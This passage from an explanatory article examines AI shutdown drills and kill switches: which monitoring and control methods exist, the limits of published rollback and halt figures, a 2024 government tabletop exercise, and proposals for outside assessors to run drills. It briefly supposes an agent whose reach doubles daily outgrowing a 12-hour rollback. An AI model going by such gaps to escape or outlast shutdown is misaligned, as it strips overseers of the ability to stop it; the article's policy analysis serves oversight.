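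The company running a model might also refuse to cooperate. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that 15 already had a basis in commercial technology. Those 15 are ready only for cases where the company cooperates and the model's users are not highly capable attackers. None of the 20 was adequate against a well-resourced state running the model itself. A drill arranged by the company can show that it is able to shut a model down, but a regulator that doubts it would do so needs control over when inspections happen and access to records the company can't edit.

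### Has anyone published a drill?

No leading developer appears to have published a full account of a shutdown drill. The nearest thing is a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), in which one company reported running at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the previous 12 months. The company also said it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. The institute found no public control plan for several other companies.

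The answer is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the drill tested. An emergency drill might rehearse a data leak without stopping a model. The 12-hour rollback and OpenAI's 35-second halt for research systems are both stated abilities, and neither figure includes the time needed to notice a problem. If an agent's reach doubled every day, as in the invented example, it would grow by about 40% during a 12-hour rollback.

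In June 2024, US officials and AI companies held a tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia to rehearse their response to a cyberattack on an AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Responding to such an attack calls for some of the same contacts and decisions as a shutdown, but the exercise did not test whether anyone can shut a model down.

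Developers have good reasons to keep some results private, because a list of copies the switch missed would help an attacker. They could still publish how long each step took, whether staff knew about the drill in advance, what share of copies stopped and whether the company has fixed the faults. California's proposed verification of kill switches could make such reports routine. An outside assessor should choose the date and scenario, and sometimes start the drill with a complaint from someone outside the company instead of an order to press the switch.
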